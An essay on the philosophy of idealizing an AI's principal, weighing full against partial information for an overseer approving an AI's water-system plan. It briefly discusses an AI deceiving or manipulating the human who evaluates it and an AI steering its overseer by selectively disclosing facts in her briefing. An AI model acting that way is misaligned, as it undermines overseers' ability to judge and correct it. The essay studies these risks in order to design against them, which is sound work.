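# Idealizing a principal with only the facts that bear on the decision

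## What a partial-information standard is and why it was proposed

The partial-information standard holds that an AI system acting for someone should follow the judgement that person would reach knowing only the facts relevant to the choice. The person the AI acts for is called the principal, and replacing their actual judgement with the one they would reach under better conditions is called idealization. Moral philosophers have used idealization since the nineteenth century to define what is good for a person, and AI researchers began using it in the 2000s to describe what a machine should aim at. The best-known philosophical versions give the idealized person every fact. The partial-information standard gives them far fewer, and most of the difficulty lies in specifying how much to leave out.

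Suppose an AI proposes a plan to rebuild a town's water system. The plan moves the supply from a river to new wells, replaces the old mains over six years and raises water bills to pay for the work. A town official must approve or reject it. The AI has run thousands of simulations of flow, corrosion and cost. The official knows public finance and has a week to decide. With what she knows now, she would approve the plan because it is cheap and the river floods. She does not know that the well water is more corrosive than the river water and will draw lead out of the old pipes in one district unless the treatment works adds an inhibitor every day. She also does not know the serial numbers of the pumps, but these have no bearing on her decision.

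The official is the principal here, and she is also the AI's overseer because she approves or rejects its actions. Her current approval seems a poor guide for the AI, since she would withdraw it if she learned about the lead. It is hard even to imagine what an official who knew everything would approve. The obvious compromise is to suppose she is told about the lead but not the serial numbers, and go by what she would then decide.

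### Approval as a target

The town could instead give the AI a goal, such as safe water at the lowest cost, and let it plan how to achieve that. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different design in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the site Arbital. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a human overseer, Hugh, would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

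Hugh does not have to rate anything in practice, so one overseer can cover many agents, and the imagined Hugh can think for longer than any real person could, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh's judgment limits the quality of Arthur's actions, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good both to him and to Hugh. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. However, Christiano expects such an agent to fail more gently than one with a badly specified goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur's work will be half-hearted, but he will not aggressively pursue a distorted version of what Hugh wants.

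Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, pointed out that the phrase "considered it at length" must be specified. Someone has to say, or the AI has to learn, what counts as considering and what the person is like when they start. Two designers could build approval-directed agents that reach opposite verdicts on the water plan because one designer imagined the official reading for an afternoon and the other imagined her taking a degree in hydrology.

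Christiano offers one concrete wording. Given a system that can answer questions in ordinary language, he would ask it how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if Hugh "understood the current situation" and had a few hours to answer. The time allowed is clear enough, but the official's case depends on what Hugh would understand. That presumably includes the lead, though the wording leaves open whether it includes the failure record of the firm that makes the inhibitor or the assumptions in the AI's corrosion model.

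Giving the imagined overseer more knowledge can also do harm. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for stopping, so he drives, however bad a collapse would be. Christiano suggests that Hugh either rate actions by what was knowable beforehand or give a very large penalty for driving onto a bridge that collapses. Imagining an official with perfect hindsight about the wells would cause the same problem.

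Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, still wants to save the core of the idea, though he rejects the training methods that Christiano built around it. Following Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, he argues that its appeal lies in who judges the AI's plans. An AI that seeks a good evaluation from a human later on has a reason to deceive or manipulate her. An AI that checks its plans against her current views does not, because she would now reject a plan to brainwash her. Byrnes leaves two problems open. The AI would need a learned stand-in for the human, because no real person could inspect billions of candidate plans, and the stand-in may judge plans differently than she would. The current human may also not understand what the AI is proposing. His example is an AI working on nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent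 plasma flux resonances", a phrase that means nothing to its supervisor. Corrosion chemistry may mean almost as little to the official. Relying on her current views protects her from manipulation but leaves her ignorant, which creates the pressure to inform her.

### The full-information standard

Philosophers faced the same problem when they tried to define a person's good by what the person wants. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), describes someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie but does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Getting what he wants would not be in his interests. The usual response is that a person's good depends on what the person would want if fully informed. Loeb (1995) traces this response to the intuitions that a person's good must connect with what moves that person, and that motives formed in knowledge of the facts are better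 than motives formed in ignorance.

The classic source is Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*. What we desire may disappoint us when we get it, so Sidgwick ties the good to what someone would desire with a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of having it. He then gives a stricter definition, on which a man's good on the whole is what he would want now if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of every course open to him. The stricter version is needed because a man might never regret a choice that changed what he wanted and left him content with less. Sidgwick found this definition intelligible and admissible, but too elaborate to be what people commonly mean by "good", and he ultimately preferred to include a dictate of reason.

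John Rawls took up the idea in 1971. For him, a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on what carrying out each plan would be like. Peter Railton gave the idea its most quoted modern form in 1986. In Railton's version, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and without errors in reasoning. The informed self advises the actual self on what to want, because a fully informed person often needs different things from an uninformed one. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, give the example of looking up film times, which is worth doing for someone who wants to see a film but pointless for a version of that person who already knows the times.

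Under the full-information standard, the judgement that counts is the one the person would reach if they knew every fact. Most of these writers were defining what is good for an individual, whereas the official is deciding for a town. Their accounts can be extended to the official fairly easily. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) thinks that his account of well-being also applies to reasons for action, and approving a water plan is an action the official needs reasons for.

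### Why all the facts may be too many

The first objection to the full-information standard is that nobody could hold all the facts in mind at once. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind the theory as a "birds-eye point of view" over all the lives we might lead. She argues that comparing lives is unlike comparing ice creams. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that eating licorice ice cream does not change one's tastes, but a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each require a certain sort of person to appreciate them from within. An adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a settled character on which to base a preference for either.

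David Sobel had called the full-information approach "unworkable" a year earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). In one of his examples, someone who tries to learn what each possible first kiss would be like can no longer experience the later ones as a person who has never kissed anyone. The natural fix is to have the idealized person forget each life before living the next, then get all the memories back at the end. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like having lived it, and that the process might drive the person insane.

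These arguments are not a proof, because, as Norlin observes, Rosati never shows that such an adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. The arguments also apply more strongly to some facts about the water plan than to others. Learning the flow rate of one well does not make it harder for the official to learn the flow rate of another. The problems arise with facts about what things are like, such as how six years of dug-up streets would feel to a shopkeeper, to a wheelchair user and to a child who has known nothing else. The only obstacle to learning the engineering facts is how many there are, which is a problem for a real official with a week to decide but not for an imagined one with as much memory as the theorist likes.

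The second objection is that even if a fully informed person is possible, her desires may not show what is good for the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. That love has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. Railton's adviser was meant to deal with such cases, since the counterpart can want one thing for himself and another for the labourer. But the adviser may not be kind. Sobel suggested that an idealized self might think its ordinary counterpart so limited that it would be better off dead. Heathwood and Shemmer both point out that requiring the adviser to be benevolent does not help, because benevolence means wanting what is good for the person, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

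Rosati put the complaint in terms of authority. A person told what her informed self wants for her may answer that this self is not really her. Rosati was unsure how far the point goes, and allowed that the informed self could keep its authority if it still addressed the concerns that led the person to seek a better view. In a 2009 article, Sobel opposes the complaint more strongly. People who arrive in a strange town ask the locals where to eat, and Sobel thinks it would be weird to refuse to do so because the resulting desires would be alien.

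Sobel seems right about restaurants because the locals give the visitor a recommendation and leave her otherwise unchanged. The more that becoming informed changes a person, the more alien her informed self becomes. Christiano has the same worry about his overseer. Someone who reflects for a very long time may care less about the real world or become convinced that she is living in a simulation, whereas a few hours at a desk under normal conditions should leave her values and beliefs much as they were.

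### A smaller set of facts

The partial-information standard is meant to keep the advantages of idealization without this drawback. It leaves the official's values, training and ordinary powers of thought as they are. It corrects her false beliefs where they bear on the plan, adds the relevant facts she lacks, and uses the verdict she would then reach. A relevance test picks out those facts.

Neither objection rules out a partial-information standard in advance. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati might accept a version limited to what the person can know, since she herself wrote of "ordinary optimal conditions" in which someone is calm and aware of the available information. Other philosophers had already required less than full information. Murphy (1999) contrasts Sidgwick and Railton, who require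 perfect or full information, with Richard Brandt, whose theory requires only established facts. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that the agent be free of false belief, and David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every true proposition.

Sobel's own reason for idealizing also suggests using a smaller set of facts. He holds that a desire formed in ignorance is for the option as the person falsely imagines it, and that information is meant to make the desire fit the real option. If so, the person doesn't need facts that don't help show what the option is like. The official needs to know about the lead to judge the actual plan, but she doesn't need the serial numbers.

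Shemmer gives a further reason, though he is discussing the advice of a fully informed self. He holds that this self should give only advice it could justify, at least in principle, to the actual person or to somebody she has reason to trust. Advice to a man about to drink petrol that he takes for gin easily meets this condition, since someone could show him evidence of what is in the glass and he already wants to stay alive. A man who has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream is harder to advise. His informed self has tasted vanilla and prefers it, but on Shemmer's view that experience gives the man himself no reason, because nothing connects it to what he already wants. The lead in the pipes is like the petrol, because the official can see the test results and already wants the town's children to be healthy.

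Several of the classic definitions already included the word "relevant". Rawls's planner reviews his options "in the light of all the relevant facts". Muehlhauser and Williamson quote the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1982 defined a person's rational wants by what they would prefer with "all the relevant factual information". Neither phrase includes a test of relevance. A theorist who wants every fact that could matter can leave the word vague, since including too many facts does no harm in theory. A partial-information standard needs a clearer definition, because relevance determines which facts it leaves out.

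### A definition and a procedure

The standard can serve as a definition or as a procedure. As a definition, it sets what the AI should aim at. The right action is the one the official would approve if she knew the relevant facts, whether or not anyone ever tells her those facts. As a procedure, it governs how a real overseer is briefed. The official receives the relevant facts, thinks about them, and signs or refuses.

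Muehlhauser and Williamson make a similar distinction about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI act on what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. Philosophers such as Railton wanted to say what it is for something to be good for a person, so their theories must give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky wanted a technique for finding out what people value, which may be useful even if it makes some mistakes. On this reading, an objection can defeat the philosophers' theories without defeating Yudkowsky's proposal.

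The partial-information standard also faces different problems as a definition and as a procedure. The definition is circular if the relevant facts are the ones that lead to the right verdict and the right verdict is the one the relevant facts lead to. The AI then has nothing to aim at. A briefing procedure can avoid this by using a separate measure of a good verdict, such as lead levels in the water ten years later. But it is open to manipulation, because whoever prepares the official's file could use it to steer the official. The definition is safer from manipulation because nobody gains from slanting a briefing that never takes place, provided the AI doesn't help decide which facts the imagined official would receive.

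A working system would probably need both. Christiano wants Arthur to sometimes consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur can already predict the answer, so that the habit is established before a prediction is wrong. The water plan is a high-stakes case, and the official would read an actual file.

What the standard requires for that file depends on the answers to four questions. The first is what makes a fact relevant. An answer would have to include the lead, exclude the serial numbers and settle the hundreds of facts in between. The second is who decides which facts reach the official (the selector), and whether that may be the same AI that wrote the plan. The third is how much information reaches her, given what she can take in and weigh before the week is out (her bandwidth). The fourth is how far the selector can move her verdict by showing her some true facts and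 withholding others (selective disclosure).

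## The case for full information: relevance cannot be defined first

If the official is to have only the relevant facts about the water plan, someone must pick them out before she decides. The strongest case against any partial-information standard is that nobody can do this without already knowing what she ought to decide. In numbered steps:

1. The right verdict on a plan is the one the principal would reach if she were informed.
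2. She is informed if she knows the relevant facts.
3. A fact is relevant if it bears on which verdict is right.
4. So the right verdict is the one she would reach if she knew the facts that bear on which verdict is right.

The last line is circular because it uses what it is meant to define. In practice, people would decide which facts are relevant by consulting their own opinion of the plan. An engineer who likes the plan may treat the corrosion tests as an operating detail, while a paediatrician puts them on the first page, and both can sincerely call their file complete.

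Supporters of the full-information standard avoid the circularity by requiring every fact in the second step, including both the lead and the pumps' serial numbers, so nobody has to sort the facts beforehand.

### Why Firth's observer knows everything

Roderick Firth developed a theory of this kind in his 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. He proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, this observer is omniscient, omnipercipient (able to imagine everything vividly), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise human. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, says that the omniscience covers only non-ethical facts, and reports Firth's remark that any plausible description of such an observer "will be a partial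 description of God."

Firth's ideal observer knows all the non-ethical facts, and both parts of this condition keep rightness out of its own definition. An observer who knew the ethical facts would already know which acts are right, so the observer's reaction would not explain what makes them right. If the observer knew only the relevant facts, Firth would have to say what they were relevant to, and the obvious answer is the rightness of the act.

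Firth's theory relies heavily on the observer's knowledge. In a passage Campbell quotes, Firth explains that he doesn't make the observer loving or compassionate because these virtues seem to help a judge mainly through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. Campbell's own observer is benevolent and needs to know only "all the relevant facts", so limiting the observer to relevant facts still appeals to people who know Firth's work well.

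Kawall (2002), in *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, shows why a theorist would want the observer to know a lot. Oedipus is a good man who acts on the best information he has, yet he marries his mother. Kawall also imagines a virtuous person who takes a mind-expanding drug and foresees terrible consequences that no ordinary virtuous person could. It would be strange to prefer the ordinary person's judgement to hers.

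Kawall asks only that the ideal observer have true beliefs about the relevant facts, and adapts a definition of relevance that Thomas Carson gave in 1984. On this definition, a proposition is relevant to a judgement if believing it would make a difference to an ideal observer's reaction. It is also relevant if it belongs to a group of propositions that would together make a difference, provided no smaller part of the group would have exactly the same effect. This is circular, because the ideal observer is already defined as someone who knows the relevant facts.

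We can read this in a way that isn't circular, so that understanding it doesn't require knowing the right verdict in advance. Suppose something other than that verdict fixes how the observer reacts to information. Kawall thinks the virtues do this, much as good eyesight lets people see without consulting a theory of vision. We can then start with any set of true beliefs and keep adding to it until no further truths, singly or in groups, would change the reaction. If V(S) is the observer's verdict given a set S of true beliefs, then S is sufficient when V(S) = V(T) for every set T of true beliefs that contains S.

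However, the set of all truths contains S, so a sufficient set always gives the same verdict as omniscience. The official's file may be much shorter than the full list of facts, but whoever certifies that it is sufficient is making a claim about what she would decide if she knew everything. On this reading, Carson's definition is coherent, and the partial-information standard becomes a way to reach the full-information verdict with fewer facts.

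### Smith's move to all true beliefs

Derek Baker makes the circularity objection explicitly in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*. His main target is Michael Smith, whose 1994 book *The Moral Problem* explained what a person has reason to do by what a fully rational and informed version of that person would want. Smith first required this counterpart to know only the relevant truths, which he understood, following Bernard Williams, as those that would change what the agent was disposed to do. Baker answers that a theory meant to explain reasons by the counterpart's choices cannot describe the counterpart's knowledge in terms of relevance, "on pain of circularity".

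In later papers Smith described the counterpart as having all true beliefs, as omniscient and as maximally informed. Two of those papers reply to critics of the 1994 book, and Baker infers that omniscience had been implicit in the theory all along. Smith's own recollection fits this. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects the book's account of how reason can criticize our basic desires, but he keeps its requirement that beliefs reflect "neither ignorance nor error", which he restates without mentioning relevance. He defends the requirement on the grounds that the book was about what a person objectively has reason to do, which depends on what her action would really bring about, whatever her evidence suggested.

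Smith also suggests a way to make full information more usable. Once we know which outcomes are desirable, we can work out what a person should do in ignorance by combining the desirability of each outcome with her own estimate of its probability. For example, a fully informed official might decide how bad lead in one district is compared with higher bills across the town, while the AI's simulations supply the probabilities. This would keep her from judging the plan with hindsight, which was the problem in Christiano's bridge example.

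### Informed approval as evidence

The circularity argument depends on its first step, which defines the right verdict as the one the informed person would reach. Most philosophers who idealize accept something like this. According to a passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, they typically believe that the idealized response constitutes the normative fact, rather than tracking a fact that exists independently of it.

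An AI's designers can instead treat the official's informed approval as evidence of what she wants, and assume that her values and the plan's effects already determine what that is. Economists and philosophers sometimes treat preferences this way. In *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, Fumagalli discusses an evidential account of welfare, on which people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if they are good judges of it. A fact is then relevant if knowing it makes the official's approval a better indicator of what she wants. This definition isn't circular, because it refers to the accuracy of her approval, which others can in principle check against something other than the approval itself.

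Baker gives the example of an archer who aims into the wind, which makes sense if the bull's-eye has a fixed position but not if the bull's-eye is defined as wherever the arrow would land when shot perfectly straight. Baker uses this example against Smith's kind of theory, which is meant to explain all practical reasons at once. Baker allows that a theorist with a narrower aim could use some independent notion of a reason to justify ignoring certain facts. The designers of the water AI have a narrower aim, so the argument does not defeat their approach as it defeats Smith's first account.

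The designers still have to define the target. Engineers can measure lead levels, but nobody can measure how large a rise in bills is worth accepting for a given reduction in lead. That depends on the official's values, and the evidence for those is what she says, chooses and regrets while knowing some facts and not others. If the designers decide that what she really wants is what she would want if informed, their reasoning is circular again, because they must first say which facts she needs. Her record can partly solve this. If she has made fifty earlier decisions about cost and safety and stands by nearly all of them, the AI can learn something about her priorities before anyone settles which facts matter to the water plan. It learns much less if the plan raises a question she has never faced.

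Christiano's Arthur is an agent that aims only at the highest expected rating, but his designer is not offering a theory of rightness and can stipulate what Hugh is to know. "Everything in the engineering survey" would be a clear rule. It would also be arbitrary until someone gave a reason to think that people who have read the survey judge water plans well, and giving that reason would mean treating their approval as evidence that a plan is good.

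### Whether an omniscient person could decide anything

Full information has its own problems. Sobel and Rosati doubted that one mind could take in all the facts about what different lives are like. Baker's objection would apply even if one could. Suppose the fully informed official knows the state of her brain and the laws that govern it, and can work out that she will sign the plan on Friday. Then there seems to be no point in her considering whether to sign.

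Baker argues that no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient. The argument has three premises. First, if someone is certain that she will do something, and her certainty does not come from having decided to do it, she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it. Second, a perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something. Third, an omniscient agent is certain of everything she will do, on grounds other than her own deliberation. The first premise exempts certainty that comes from a decision because people often know what they will do from having decided to do it, and such knowledge does not prevent rational deliberation.

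The philosopher David Hunt had objected to earlier arguments of this kind, saying that knowing you will do something does not make it inevitable. Baker replies with a short proof that an omniscient agent would have to reason as if it did. In a slightly simplified version of the proof, let p mean that the official signs, and let □p mean that p is true whatever she can still bring about by her choices.

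- If p is true, she is certain of it. Her certainty rests on overwhelming evidence, so she cannot give it up by choosing to.
- A rational person who is certain of p, and who knows that p depends on her decision, cannot decide against p while she remains certain.
- So if p is true, □(she does not decide against p).
- If she cannot decide against signing, she cannot bring it about that she does not sign. So if p is true, □p.

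Smith cannot make the most natural repair, which is to let the idealized agent set aside what she knows about her own choice, much as a teacher ignores a student's taste in music while marking an essay. Baker points out that it is reasonable to set aside only information that is irrelevant or likely to mislead, and that a theorist like Smith has no independent notion of relevance. The circularity that led Smith to require omniscience also prevents him from making an exception to it. He cannot easily settle for a nearly perfect agent either, since one could reduce her knowledge, her self-control or her consistency, and Baker sees no principled way to choose among them.

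Baker leaves open whether the argument applies to narrower theories, such as Railton's account of a person's good. The repair seems reasonable for the water plan. The AI's designers want the official's judgement, and telling her what it will be would stop her from forming one. But they would have to leave out more than the verdict. If she knows that contractors will be drilling the wells next spring, she can infer that she signed. She would need to know what would happen if she signed and if she refused, but not which she will do. Even that may reveal too much if she will be running the water system, since the results would then depend on her later choices. A full-information standard for real decisions therefore needs at least one rule about what to leave out, though the rule doesn't require anyone to rank facts by importance.

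### Weather on Alpha Centauri

Another worry is that an observer who knew everything might respond to facts no human would think of considering. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2006) gives the example of an observer whose view of a white lie varies with the weather on the fifth planet of Alpha Centauri. A person or an AI could hardly predict how such an observer would react.

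Kawall replies that the possibility of remote facts changing an ideal observer's reactions is about as serious as the possibility that an evil demon is deceiving us about everything. Nobody has explained why an ideal observer would care about the weather in some distant place. If the observer is virtuous, the best guide to its reactions is the behaviour of virtuous people, and they ignore such facts. For example, Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933, apparently did not take the motion of distant comets into account. We cannot be certain that an ideal observer would agree with her, but Kawall thinks moral knowledge requires only that our predictions of its reactions be reliable.

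This seems right about the weather. It also does not use "relevant" circularly, because Kawall predicts that certain facts would leave the observer unmoved and gives evidence for this. The official's past decisions are similar evidence that serial numbers would not sway her.

Kawall's reply is weaker for facts that would obviously matter but that nobody can discover, such as consequences too remote to predict or the real motives of a very good liar. Kawall accepts that these could determine whether an act is right, but attributes our ignorance of them to human limits, which every moral theory has to accept, and adds that an act can be justified by what the agent could know without being right. This is a fair defence of a definition of rightness, but an AI has to act on its estimate of the fully informed verdict, and the full-information standard doesn't help anyone find that verdict. If the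 inhibitor's manufacturer is secretly close to bankruptcy, an omniscient official would rightly reject the plan, but an AI that doesn't know about the manufacturer's finances will predict that she would approve it.

### An observer built from ordinary people

Ben-Moshe tries to avoid both circularity and omniscience with what he calls a modest ideal observer, which he takes from Adam Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). According to Smith, we approve of someone's conduct when we imagine ourselves in their place and find that our feelings match theirs. Other people judge us in the same way, and we learn to see ourselves through their eyes. We also notice that they are sometimes ignorant or have a personal stake, so we come to imagine a spectator who is well informed and impartial.

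At first this spectator shares the prejudices of the society it comes from. Ben-Moshe argues that better information and wider sympathy can correct them, and gives the example of John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton answered the claim that Africans deserved little compassion because parents and children in Africa commonly sold one another. He had lived among Africans and had never heard of a case.

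This kind of spectator does not know its own future, so Baker's argument does not apply to it. It also knows the kinds of things people know, which makes its reactions easier to predict than those of a godlike observer. Ben-Moshe recognizes the circularity problem and says that the conditions for good judgement cannot be defined as those that produce the right results. He admits that he assumes from the start that moral judgement is impartial, but argues that this assumption is thin. Even slaveholders expect impartiality in disputes between slaveholders, and his theory relies on experience to extend that impartiality to everyone else.

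Ben-Moshe does not defend "relevant facts" in the same way. His spectator must know "all the relevant non-normative facts", which excludes moral conclusions, as it did for Firth. But he lets the amount of knowledge required vary with the situation. He considers this a strength and compares it to the way Williams deliberately left the conditions for good deliberation open. Relevance therefore has no independent definition, and the official would still need someone to tell her whether the inhibitor's failure record belongs in her file. Ben-Moshe also concedes that a complicated political decision, which the water plan may well be, might require more information than ordinary people can handle.

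Newton's essay suggests a partial test of relevance, which is whether a fact contradicts a claim someone has used to argue about the decision. The facts he reports contradict claims that defenders of the slave trade used to justify it, and a reader can check that without first deciding whether the trade was wrong. If the case for the water plan is that well water is safer than river water, the corrosion results belong in the official's file whatever anyone thinks of the plan. But the test would miss a fact that contradicts nobody's argument. If the new wells would dry up a stream in the next valley, and neither the AI nor its critics had mentioned the stream, the official would not hear about it.

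## Relevant facts as those that would change the choice

One way out of the circle is a causal test, on which a fact is relevant to a decision if knowing it would change what the person wants or does. The lead is relevant because the official would stop wanting to sign if she heard about it. Reading the pumps' serial numbers would not change how she feels about the plan, so they are irrelevant. Nobody needs an opinion of the plan to apply the test, and an AI that could predict the official's reactions could run it on thousands of facts.

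### Brandt's definitions

Richard Brandt gave the most detailed version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He defined a person's rational desires as those she would still have after considering all the available relevant information. Velleman (1988), in a critique, explains what Brandt means by "available" and "relevant". Available information includes the principles of logic, whatever the science of the person's day accepts, and whatever publicly accessible evidence supports, including what other people report about themselves. Information is relevant if having it in mind would change what the person tends to do or how attractive she finds some outcome.

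Rosati groups Brandt with the full-information theorists, but Brandt requires much less information than they do. If the inhibitor's manufacturer is secretly close to bankruptcy and no public evidence points to it, Brandt's official does not need to know. Brandt's definition of "available" fits an AI's private findings less well. The AI may be the only party that knows about the corrosion, because it ran the simulations and nobody has published them. Read strictly, the definition would make information about the lead unavailable until the AI released its results, so the AI could keep a fact out of the standard by withholding it. Designers who borrowed the definition would have to count as available any evidence the AI could make public.

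On Brandt's definition, a fact is relevant if adding it to what the official already knows would change how strongly she leans towards signing, even slightly. A stricter definition would count the fact only if it reversed her verdict. Suppose she leans towards signing by six points, and the news that a main road will close for a month takes off one point. The road closure is relevant on Brandt's definition but not on the stricter one. The stricter definition gives her fewer facts to consider, but it leaves out facts that would reverse her verdict only in combination.

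Brandt called the process of testing a desire against the facts "cognitive psychotherapy", though it doesn't require a therapist. In his description, which Sennett quotes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person confronts the desire with relevant information "by repeatedly representing it", as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because each might bring in someone else's values. The official would go over the corrosion results several times, with photographs of the pipes, on a morning when she was rested, and nobody would tell her that the risk was unacceptable.

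Adrian Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, explains that Brandt thought people learn many of their desires by association, sometimes accidentally. An infant who gets comfort and condensed milk together may grow into an adult who craves condensed milk and neglects friends. Brandt expected the craving to weaken if the adult repeatedly attended to the difference between milk and comfort, so he would call it irrational. On his view, a desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it.

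Brandt wanted a procedure with no values built into it. According to Piper, he was trying to avoid a common complaint about Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would choose under certain imagined conditions. Critics said Rawls had chosen conditions that already favoured a liberal democratic answer.

### The version Smith took from Williams

Michael Smith's first account of relevant truths, in *The Moral Problem*, relied on a sentence that Bernard Williams published in 1981. According to that sentence, as Baker quotes it, a fact is relevant if an agent who knew it would be disposed to act "in virtue of some element in" their existing set of desires.

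Williams's version is narrower than Brandt's definition because it requires a fact to bear on something the person already wants. The lead is relevant because the official wants to keep the town's children healthy. Suppose instead that thinking about corrosion tables gives her a headache, which puts her off the plan. Brandt's definition counts the tables as relevant because thinking about them changed what she tends to do, but Williams's counts them only if what they report also bears on something she wants.

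Both versions seem to avoid the circularity, because a psychologist could find out which facts would change the official's inclinations without having any view about water.

Piper calls Brandt's definition circular because Brandt holds both that information is relevant if it affects desires and that it affects desires if it is relevant. That charge seems wrong. Any definition can be read in both directions. If a bachelor is by definition an unmarried man, then any unmarried man is a bachelor. A definition is viciously circular when nobody can identify either side without first identifying the other, but we can discover that a fact moves someone without first deciding that it is relevant. Piper's better argument is that a purely causal notion of relevance is too weak a basis for criticizing anybody.

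### The drinker who reads the medical journals

Piper imagines someone who wants to drink himself into oblivion and has read in *The New England Journal of Medicine* what alcohol does to the liver and how it shortens life. The articles do not affect his desire, so by Brandt's definition they are irrelevant to it, and his friends cannot accuse him of ignoring relevant information. If no information would affect the desire, it counts as rational. Sennett describes an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends, and whose desire counts as rational for the same reason. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly and so early that nothing will dislodge them, and wrote that "by my definition these qualify as rational".

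Brandt's best defence is that reading a journal is not cognitive psychotherapy, since the drinker may never have thought about his liver vividly, repeatedly or while sober. Sennett dismisses this defence as speculation at best, and at worst as assuming what it needs to prove. He would be right if continued drinking were the only sign that the drinker had not taken in the facts. But we can also ask the drinker to describe what his next five years will probably be like, and if he cannot, he has not understood what he read. The defence therefore works in some cases, but if the drinker describes those years accurately and keeps drinking, Brandt has to call his desire rational.

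The objection is less serious for an AI that aims at the official's informed verdict than it was for Brandt, who needed to be able to say that the drinker had gone wrong. If a fact would not change the official's verdict whatever else she learned, the AI can safely leave it out of the imagined briefing.

Leaving it out of a real briefing is harder to justify, because the AI may be wrong about what would change the official's choice. Councillors and journalists will read the file too, and some of them may care about things she does not. She may also change her mind later, and if she then asks why nobody told her about a problem, she is unlikely to accept the answer that she would not have cared. Piper points out that people often later judge a choice poor by their own standards, yet on Brandt's definition anything that did not affect the choice when they made it was irrelevant at that time.

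Sennett sketches a classification that handles the drinker better. A desire would be irrational if learning the facts would alter it, rational if learning them would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if learning them would have no effect. The water AI's designers could classify the official's approval in a similar way. If no fact about the plan could change her approval, she may be approving out of habit or loyalty to a colleague, in which case her approval is weak evidence about the plan.

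### Vivid facts that are beside the point

Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, which Shemmer lists among the criticisms of full-information theories, contains the opposite complaint. Facts that don't bear on a decision can still change what people want, particularly if people picture them vividly. For example, a patient who needs an operation might refuse it after watching an accurate film of someone else having it. She already knew the risks, recovery time and odds of success, and the film gave her no reason to revise her view of them. On the causal test, the film was relevant because it changed her mind.

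Brandt could reply that he asks for repetition as well as vividness. If the patient's reaction comes from an accidental link between the sight of blood and danger, it should fade as she goes over the matter repeatedly and notices the difference. This is plausible, since most medical students get used to blood.

However, repetition also weakens reactions that people have good reason to keep. Brandt had a similar worry. In a passage that Piper quotes, he notes that if a desire were irrational whenever repeated reflection could conceivably weaken it, then a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother would be irrational. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually weaken it. Piper replies that this draws no distinction, because what would actually happen is as hypothetical as what conceivably could.

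Piper's answer is too quick. Any wine glass could conceivably break, but only some would break if they fell from a low table onto a carpet. Brandt's real difficulty is that repeated exposure to the facts would weaken some sound reactions. Someone who reads about lead poisoning every day for a month will probably end up less alarmed, even though the pipes are still as dangerous as they were.

Shemmer describes a man whose fully informed self goes through a religious conversion without making any mistake. The information permits the conversion but does not require it. The convert wants the actual man to convert too, but Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for him to do so, even if someone told him what his informed self wanted. The conclusions a fact gives someone reason to draw can differ from the changes it happens to cause in him, and a theorist who defines relevance by effects alone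 cannot appeal to that difference.

### The same fact in different words

Velleman objects that the effect of a fact depends on how the person represents it. The official will learn about the lead from a percentage, a sentence, a map or a photograph, and she may react differently to each.

Psychologists have often found such differences even between logically equivalent descriptions. In the best-known experiment, people choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. Some read that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of them choose the first. Others read that 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. Most of them choose the second.

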